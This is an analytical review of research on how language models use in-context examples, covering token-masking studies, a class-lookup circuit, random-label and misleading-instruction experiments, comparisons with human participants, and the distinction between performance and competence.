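Much of a prompt's text is neither an input nor a label. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, sorted the tokens of four-example prompts into three main kinds. Template tokens are the repeated parts of the layout, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Stopword tokens are punctuation and common function words in the inputs. Content tokens are the remaining words in the inputs.

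The model first processed the whole prompt as usual. The researchers then restricted which tokens in the examples the test question could attend to, but always left the instruction and the labels visible. The table gives the paper's average accuracy, apparently across six classification datasets.

| Visible to the question, besides labels | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 33B |
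|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole examples | 58.0% | 70.7% | 73.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Template and stopword tokens | 57.1% | 66.9% | 72.3% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| Template tokens | 56.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Stopword tokens | 53.2% | 59.4% | 62.9% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| Content tokens | 34.3% | 37.9% | 39.2% | 49.5% | 47.9% |
| No examples at all | 19.5% | 36.0% | 53.3% | 59.5% | 54.6% |

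Five models kept 89% to 98% of the gain from examples when the examples' content tokens were hidden from the question. When only the content tokens and labels were visible, three of the models did worse than with no examples.

The models may have used the articles as well as the layout. The template tokens had attended to the articles before the researchers hid them, so the hidden states of the template tokens could contain a summary. To test this, Bai and colleagues deleted the content tokens from the prompt, which left no articles to summarise.

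| Content tokens | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the question | 57.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 80.1% |
| Deleted from the prompt | 44.3% | 54.9% | 65.1% | 70.4% |

Accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower when the content was deleted. In Llama 33B, the examples kept 94% of their benefit with the content hidden and 59% with it deleted. So some of the benefit seems to come from content that reaches the answer through other tokens. But more than half remained without any content words, so the labels, layout and stopwords were useful on their own.

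The comparison probably overstates how much the template tokens summarise. Deleting every content word leaves only labels, punctuation and headings, and this unfamiliar format could itself lower accuracy. A better control would replace the articles with unrelated text of the same length and block attention from the question to that text.

The meaning of the template words also mattered. When Bai and colleagues replaced them with random strings, Llama 33B's accuracy fell to 68.2% if the strings were the same in every example and to 64.2% if they differed. Repetition therefore seems to help even when the repeated text is meaningless, as it did in Shivagunde and colleagues' tests of random-word instructions.

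It is less clear that template tokens are necessary. The paper also reports scores with only the template tokens hidden. For three models, these are identical to the scores with both template tokens and stopwords hidden on all four datasets in the main tables, which may be a copying error. The two sets of scores differ for Gemma 3 4B, which averaged 81% accuracy with only template tokens hidden and 18% with stopwords hidden too. In that model, at least, stopwords could mostly replace template tokens.

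### A lookup by class

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives the most complete account so far of what a model stores from each example. It covers only prompts with up to 12 examples, in which short texts belong to one of two classes and the labels are usually arbitrary. The main models tested are Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

According to the paper, each label's hidden state comes to hold both the label and the class of the text before it. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B add the class. When the model reaches the question, about 90 heads in later layers attend to labels stored with the question's class and copy them towards the answer. In the prompt with "foo" and "bar", a sentence about a steak would match the labels that followed other sentences about food.

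The paper measures effects in nats, a logarithmic unit. A lead of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, replacing one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class, while keeping its label, reduced the right label's lead by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class changed the lead by only 0.08 nats, which is within the margin of error, so the sentence evidently affected the answer only through its class.

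Whether a model appears to use a sentence's content can therefore depend on what replaces it. A researcher who swapped one complaint about food for another might see no change and conclude that the model had ignored the sentence. Swapping the complaint for praise would show that the model had used it. The size of the effect varies a lot. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing the class worsened predictions by only 0.23 nats in one set of prompts but by 1.92 nats in another.

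The lookup doesn't depend on the words having a meaning. The study found the same kind of circuit for the invented words labelled "quil" and "zorp" as for topics such as animals and food. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose from about 20% with one example per class to 96% with six. The one-example score is below 50% because the model often gave neither label.

The models never learned some rules, such as those based on a word's third letter or on whether it had an odd or even number of letters, however many examples the prompt contained. The models' hidden states didn't represent these features in a simple form. When the researchers added the missing class signal by hand, accuracy on such rules rose from 50% to 71%. The models could therefore learn a new link between a class and a label, but only if they could already recognise the class.

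Repeated labels seem to trigger the lookup. Early heads detect whether any label has appeared twice, and this signal shifts the later heads' attention from the start of the prompt to the labels. When no label was repeated, Qwen3-4B answered with one of the labels only 10% of the time, though Llama-3.2-3B still did so 67% of the time. A prompt with wrong but repeated labels could therefore trigger the same lookup as one with real examples.

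The circuit may also help explain why random labels do so little harm on familiar tasks. The researchers used a concept's own words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", then swapped them. By comparing the two versions, they split the model's preference for the right label into a part that followed the examples and a part that followed the meaning of the words. The table shows both parts in nats for four sizes of Qwen3.

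| Model | Follows the examples | Follows word meaning | Lead with ordinary labels | Lead with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 |

The two parts add up when the labels are ordinary and oppose each other when the labels are exchanged. The test did not include random labels, but they should make the part that follows the examples cancel out on average, leaving only the other part. In the 4B model, that part would still make the ordinary answer about 12 times as likely as the other answer. The labels "foo" and "bar" have no useful meaning for the model to rely on. The part that follows the examples grows faster with model size, which fits the earlier finding that larger models are more likely to follow reversed labels.

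The evidence for the circuit is unusually thorough, but several predictions based on the circuit failed. A formula for how the later heads divide their attention worked for prompts with 12 examples but not for prompts with 18. The researchers eventually had to include 189 heads to explain Qwen3-4B's answers when the labels were meaningful words. The account also doesn't cover worked reasoning, long answers or tasks with many classes.

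### Between memory and algorithm

A model that can follow rules about invented words can't be relying only on memorised text. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this with sequences of randomly chosen tokens that were almost certainly not in any training text. In the simplest task, a model saw a random sequence and later had to complete a repeat of it. All the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters scored 93% or more.

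Pythia-12B did worse on harder versions. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7% when ten random tokens interrupted a ten-token pattern and ten different ones interrupted the repeat. In another task, the answer in every example was the word in the same one of four positions. Pythia-12B scored 78% for the first position and 90% for the last, but only 22% and 30% for the second and third.

The models also copied rare tokens less reliably than common ones. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token was from its position in the model's vocabulary list, and found a correlation of −0.76 between that position and Pythia-12B's accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads follow a copying rule that applies to any token, but an exact rule of that kind would copy rare and common tokens equally reliably. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation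 nor the execution of a symbolic algorithm. It could still be an algorithm that works imperfectly because the model has had less training in representing rare tokens.

This matters for imitation prompts because not all gibberish is equivalent. A prompt of rare tokens might fail where one of common words in random order would succeed, though both are meaningless.

### Comparing examples with random text

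Examples also change the hidden states just by making the prompt longer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tried to separate this effect from that of their content in 12 open models. The main task was to sort 204 news texts in Ukrainian into seven topics. For each model, Ovcharov compared the hidden state at the point of the answer with and without examples, using one minus the cosine similarity as the size of the shift. He then replaced the examples with random text of the same length and subtracted that shift from the first:

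content shift = shift from real examples − shift from random text

The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Shift from examples | Shift from random text | Content shift | Change in accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | +23.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | +47.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | +14.7 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | +2.5 points |
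| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | −2.5 points |

The content shift, but not the total shift, predicted how much a model benefited from examples. Its rank correlation with that benefit was 0.65 (p = 0.043) over the ten models that gave valid answers. On a second task, predicting the outcome of court cases, the correlation was 0.59 and not statistically significant (p = 0.074). According to the abstract, length accounts for 40% to 79% of the total shift, but in the detailed results its share ranges from about 11% to 79% and exceeds 40% in only three of the 12 models.

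The correlation is based on only ten models, and it falls to 0.50 without Granite 8B. Random text also lacks the normal grammar and mix of words found in real examples. Niu and colleagues found that models process unusual tokens differently, so the shift from random text may reflect more than length.

Subtracting one shift from the other is also a rough way to isolate the effect of content. Real examples and random text could move a hidden state equally far in different directions, and the content shift would then be zero even if the content made a large difference. "Content" may also include the topic names and the form of the answers. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples, less than it would get by guessing among seven topics, so much of its gain probably came from learning how to answer.

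Ovcharov also ran a causal test on Llama 3.3 70B by blocking attention from the last token to the examples. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% the model scored with no examples. He concludes that the examples were hurting the model's performance, but the rise amounts to only seven questions out of 204. The test covered only this model, in a version quantised (compressed) to 4-bit numbers, and the compression may have affected how the model used examples. Ovcharov suggests adding controls with shuffled examples and wrong labels, which would keep the text natural and show more precisely which parts of an example change the hidden state.

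## Whether matching results show a lack of understanding

When an imitation prompt raises a model's score as much as real examples do, the result may seem to show that the model doesn't understand examples.

1. Imitation prompts help the model as much as real examples do.
2. If the model used the content of the examples, removing that content would reduce the help.
3. So the model does not use the content.
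4. Understanding examples requires using their content.
5. So the model does not understand them.

Steps 1 and 2 imply step 3, and steps 3 and 4 imply step 5. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject step 1, 2 or 4.

### How far the researchers go

Webson and Pavlick come closest to this argument, though they study instructions rather than examples. They expect people who understand an instruction to do better with it than with a misleading instruction, irrelevant chat or nothing. Most of their models did about as well with irrelevant chat as with a proper instruction. They write that this "casts major doubts on whether models understand prompts as instructions", but they limit the doubt to understanding that resembles a person's.

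They also reject step 3. If the models had ignored their prompts, every kind of prompt would have worked equally well, but the models learned faster with proper or irrelevant instructions than with misleading ones or none. They acknowledge that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, since a person could understand an instruction but ignore it, or find the task too hard for the instruction to help.

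Qin and colleagues question whether models can reason by analogy. They write about their mathematics results that models "cannot yet perform analogical reasoning on these tasks", but in their conclusion they write only that models "cannot always" do it. They cite psychological research for the view that irrelevant experiences rarely help people, but they didn't test people themselves. Their main explanation, that the accuracy of examples matters more than their relevance, is hard to reconcile with step 3, because if correct solutions help more than random numbers, the model must be using some of the content.

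De Wynter asks whether in-context learning counts as learning. Learning theory requires a learner to keep its errors low even when new cases differ in distribution from the examples. De Wynter argues that in-context learning fits this definition mathematically, but found that accuracy fell as the test questions became less like the examples. De Wynter therefore calls it "a form of learning, albeit not a robust one". Average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples, which is further evidence that the models used them.

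Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, quoted in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), make a version of this argument about worked examples. They found that examples with corrupted symbols did about as well as intact ones. They suggest that worked examples help models imitate the prompt, and that the benefit is "conceivably less related to their reasoning abilities". None of these researchers defends all five steps.

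### The wrong map on a familiar road

Step 1 is true only of some models, tasks and imitations. Random labels barely lowered most models' scores on familiar classification tasks, but random words gave Llama-2-70B none of the benefit of real instructions, and a robot given demonstrations of the wrong task could do almost nothing. A sceptic can reply that a few matches are enough. Webson and Pavlick write that "existence proofs alone are still alarming", because they would not expect a reader who understands instructions to do well with nonsense on any task. This reply makes the argument depend more on step 2.

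Step 2 fails when the examples tell the model something it already knows. Suppose a woman drives home from work with a map of another city. She gets home as quickly as she would with the right map because she knows the way, so this isn't evidence that she can't read maps. To find out, we would have to send her to an unfamiliar city and see whether she did better with the right map than with the wrong one.

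She may even have looked at the map, noticed that the street names were wrong and put it away. She would then have ignored the map because she understood it, but she would have arrived at the same time as a driver who never unfolded it.

A model that uses examples whenever it needs them could still produce a high recovered gain. For example, a model might know the answers to 90% of the questions but score only 60% without examples, because it often answers in the wrong form. An imitation that fixes the form raises the score to 90%. Real examples also fix the form, and they help the model answer half of the questions it couldn't otherwise answer, which raises the score to 95%. The imitation therefore recovers 30 of the 35 points, or 86%, even though the model used the content of the real examples wherever that content could make a difference.

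Even where the first two steps hold, they support a conclusion only about one model, one task and one kind of prompt. Step 3 wrongly generalizes from "didn't need the content here" to "never uses the content". For example, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored above chance on familiar tasks even with random labels, but they also learned arbitrary labels, which they could do only by using the examples.

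### Misleading text and gibberish

The map example also suggests the sceptic's best reply. If we tell the driver to follow the map and she still drives home, we might reasonably wonder whether she can read it or understood the instruction. Likewise, text that clearly points to a different task should affect the answers of a reader who understands it.

Webson and Pavlick found a case of this in T0++, a model trained to follow instructions. Without any examples, it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked whether the sentence was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. Redundant content can't fully explain this result, because the prompt asked for something else.

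However, T0++ was the only model in the study whose accuracy differed significantly between proper instructions and every other category. The content of its instructions affected its performance, but it did not reliably do the task each one described.

It is also odd that random-word instructions raised GPT2-xl's average score by 12 points, because a reader who understood the examples would have no reason to gain from random words. Part of the improvement in that model must come from something other than meaning. This doesn't show that every improvement does, and the strongest models gained much less from random words.

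Webson and Pavlick also found models too sensitive to the answer words. The models learned much more slowly when the answers were "agree" and "disagree" than when they were "yes" and "no". T0 learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" than from a proper one with "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick expect the opposite from people, and cite an experiment in which adults reached 60% accuracy on an arbitrary pairing after 18 trials. But those adults only had to match larger and smaller quantities with shapes, which is much easier than judging what follows from a text.

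The same tests also give some evidence against the sceptical view. After 32 training examples, the small model ALBERT was 22 points more accurate when "yes" and "no" had their usual roles than when they were swapped. It therefore relied on the words' ordinary meanings, even though the wording of the instruction made little difference.

### People given the same instructions

Treating matching results as a lack of understanding assumes that people would respond differently. In the 2023 study, Webson, Pavlick and two other researchers tested this assumption by showing people a passage, an instruction and a sentence, and asking them to choose "Yes" or "No". They collected 597 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded 93 people who had finished suspiciously fast. Each person answered one test question before any others, so nobody could learn the task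 through practice.

The study paired misleading instructions with examples where the instructed task and the inference task had opposite answers, so a person's answer showed which task they had done. One passage said that a male rabbit is called a "buck" and a female a "doe". The next sentence wrongly called a female rabbit a buck, and the instruction asked whether that sentence shared many words with the passage. The answer to that question was "Yes", but the answer to the inference task was "No" because the passage didn't support the sentence.

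People did the inference task about as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. One irrelevant instruction was a complaint about inflections in English. In the earlier study, a model scored 72% with it, and Webson and Pavlick wrote that it was difficult to imagine a person doing so. In the new study, people scored 79% with it. The new questions were easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the four models in the new study scored between 67% and 83% on the same questions people answered.

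This is good evidence against step 2. People who fully understood English did not need a relevant instruction, and their scores with an irrelevant one did not show whether they could follow instructions. They probably relied on the layout. The irrelevant prompts put the last sentence in quotation marks, followed it with a question mark and offered a choice of "Yes" or "No", which strongly suggests that the task is to say whether the sentence is true.

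When given misleading instructions, people generally did what the instruction asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently. When the instruction asked whether the passage and the sentence had the same meaning, people scored zero on the inference task because they answered the question they were asked. GPT-4 and T0++ scored 100% because they did the inference task every time. Each model was tested on only five items with that instruction, but the overall difference between people and most of the models supports the sceptic's reply about misleading text.

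The study covers only one task, which people may be especially likely to default to when they see a passage followed by a statement. Its models date from 2023 or earlier, and the results for GPT-4 suggest the difference was already shrinking. Familiarity with such studies may also have affected how people responded. In a pilot, 29 people who had never taken part in language research followed misleading instructions more strictly than a sample that included experienced participants.

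A second pilot, with a handful of students, was closer to giving a model in-context examples. Each student answered 32 questions under a single instruction. After each question, some learned whether their answer was right for the inference task, regardless of their instruction. A student whose instruction asked about paraphrases soon worked out that the feedback was based on inference and switched to that task. Of two students whose instruction asked about grammar, one stayed confused and the other worked out the real task.

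Even without feedback, some students reinterpreted the grammar instruction. Every sentence they saw was grammatical, so the question seemed pointless, and one student decided that "grammar" might include whether the text supported the statement. So people can override a misleading instruction when the examples suggest another task. Most of the models that Webson and Pavlick tested in 2021 had learned from correctly labelled examples, which makes their success with misleading instructions less strange than T0++'s success without examples.

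### Empty reasons at a copying machine

Psychologists tested imitations of meaningful text on people long before language models existed. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to use it first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason or an empty ("placebic") one. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

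| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

For a small favour, the empty reason produced 97% of the gain that the real one did. For a large favour, it produced none. If we had only the small-favour results, we would conclude, by an argument like the one about language models, that people don't understand reasons. The large-favour results suggest that people understood the reasons well enough but paid attention to them only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

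These results are uncertain. A statistics blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that the 33-point effect of the empty reason on small favours has a standard error of 14 points. The difference between its effects on small and large favours is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19, so a 95% interval would include zero. The post also criticises later writers who left out the condition that the favour be small and reported that any reason works. That mistake resembles step 3, which applies a result from one situation to all situations.

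A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. In one of its studies, people at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick, so the content of the reason mattered. The requests were worded differently from those in the original, so the comparison is inexact. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

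In another experiment by Langer and colleagues, 40 secretaries received a memo whose only instruction was to return it to a room that didn't exist. Nine of the ten who received it in the usual style of office memos sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in other styles. The difference is significant only in a one-sided test. The researchers describe the response as mindless, but the secretaries had to read the memo to know where to send it. They understood what it said and presumably didn't ask whether it made sense.

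Langer and colleagues distinguish between ignoring information because it is irrelevant and ignoring it because it is already known. They also admit that people in their experiments may have been thinking about something other than what the researchers expected. Both points apply to a model that seems to ignore its examples.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. Cheating can raise a student's performance above their competence, and nerves can lower it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for models as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily question what a model's successes show but often treat its failures as proof that it lacks an ability.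 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns against reading human traits into models too easily and against dismissing abilities that don't appear in a familiar form.

A test can hide a model's ability by making extra demands. For instance, asking a model which of two sentences is better English requires it to judge grammar explicitly. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences does not require this, and often produces better results. Limits on computation can also hide an ability, as when a model fails a problem when it must answer immediately but solves it when it has room to reason.

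Millière and Rathkopf also describe how processes inside a model can interfere with each other. For example, a small network can learn a general method for a type of addition while answers it memorised earlier still spoil its test results. Something similar may happen with imitation prompts. The smaller Qwen3 models had a tendency to follow exchanged labels, but the ordinary meanings of the words almost cancelled it. Such a model would seem not to use its examples if it were judged only by its answers.

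Comparisons with people can also be unfair when people and models are tested under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no context. When a later researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. A related bias, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls anthropofabulation, is to judge models against an exaggerated picture of human ability. It leads researchers to excuse people's errors as slips but treat similar errors by a model as evidence that it lacks competence.

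People often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, they may accept that if all students read, and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to people and to several language models. Both were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. A model that responded only to an argument's form would have treated believable and unbelievable versions alike, but these models were influenced too much by content.

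A defender of a model could use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse any failure by blaming it on some hidden obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary demand only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. A defender who blames a model's insensitivity to examples on the need to answer immediately should therefore show that the model uses the examples when it can reason before answering. Several recent models did this in numerical tests, but that is no evidence about an older model on another task.

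### What "understanding" requires

Step 4 is hard to assess because "understanding an example" can mean several things. One is following the rule that the example gives. If a model can't apply the rule from a consistent set of examples with "quil" and "zorp" to new words, it hasn't understood the examples. Random labels don't give a rule, so a model that classifies film reviews correctly despite them hasn't failed to follow one. A misleading instruction is a better test of this kind of understanding than an irrelevant one because it clearly states a task.

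Understanding an example can also mean identifying the task it belongs to. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that a model can learn tasks efficiently from examples if its training text was a mixture of hidden tasks and some further assumptions hold. In their analysis, the examples mainly help the model pick out one of these tasks rather than learn a new one. A model that recognised the task as sentiment classification from the reviews and the label words would have understood the examples in this sense, even if it scored the same with correct and random labels.

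The argument can seem stronger than it is because it uses "content" in two senses. When the evidence comes from random labels, the content that made no difference is the correct pairing of inputs and labels. But step 4 is true only if "content" means everything informative in the examples, because a model can ignore the pairings and still use the rest.

In a more demanding sense, understanding means grasping what words mean. The essay *Unreasonable Effectiveness* quotes Bender and Koller's 2020 claim that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Prompt experiments do little to support or refute this claim, because it is about how models learn. If it is right, a text-only model wouldn't grasp the meaning of its examples even if it used every detail of them perfectly. The success of a few imitation prompts also wouldn't make the claim true if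 it is wrong.

Webson and Pavlick's claim concerns another question, whether models understand instructions as people do. A model could differ from people here and still have a real ability. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers correctly by a method no person uses. They would call it competent if the method worked for new numbers, but not if the model had only memorised a table of sums. By this standard, the important question is whether what a model takes from examples works on new cases.

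### Results that would count for each side

Gains from real examples don't prove understanding either. The examples may only have shown the model how to write its answers, or the model may have copied the label of the most similar example or picked up a rule about single words that happens to work. Webson and Pavlick therefore treat a difference between proper and improper prompts as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

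A better test compares several kinds of prompt. The table shows roughly what four idealised models would do in a task with two equally common labels. "High" means well above guessing.

| How the model answers | Familiar labels, correct | Familiar labels, random | Arbitrary labels, consistent | Arbitrary labels, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the task and ignores the pairings | High | High | 50% | 50% |
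| Relies only on the pairings | High | 50% | High | 50% |
| Recognises the task and uses the pairings when it needs them | High | High | High | 50% |
| Repeats the last label | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The best-known matching results come from the first two columns of scores, where a model that never uses the pairings looks the same as one that uses them only when necessary. Testing with consistent arbitrary labels distinguishes the two models. A model could still do well on that test by following a shallow rule, so the questions should include cases where the obvious words suggest the wrong answer, such as a review that calls a film "anything but wonderful".

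A model would give strong evidence of understanding, in the sense of following a rule, if its answers changed whenever an edit to the examples changed the rule and stayed the same when an edit changed only the wording. It should also apply the rule to inputs that look unlike the examples. Its explanation of the rule would add to the evidence only if the explanation predicted its answers to new questions.

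The sceptic's case would be strong if a model gave the same answers whatever rule the examples showed, on a task where it couldn't already know the answer. The experimenter would have to show separately that the model could recognise the classes and produce the labels, and give it enough room to reason. People given the same prompts would also have to change their answers when the rule changed. The 2023 study of misleading instructions comes close to this design because each answer showed which task the person or model had done, but people and models readily did its inference task without a proper instruction.
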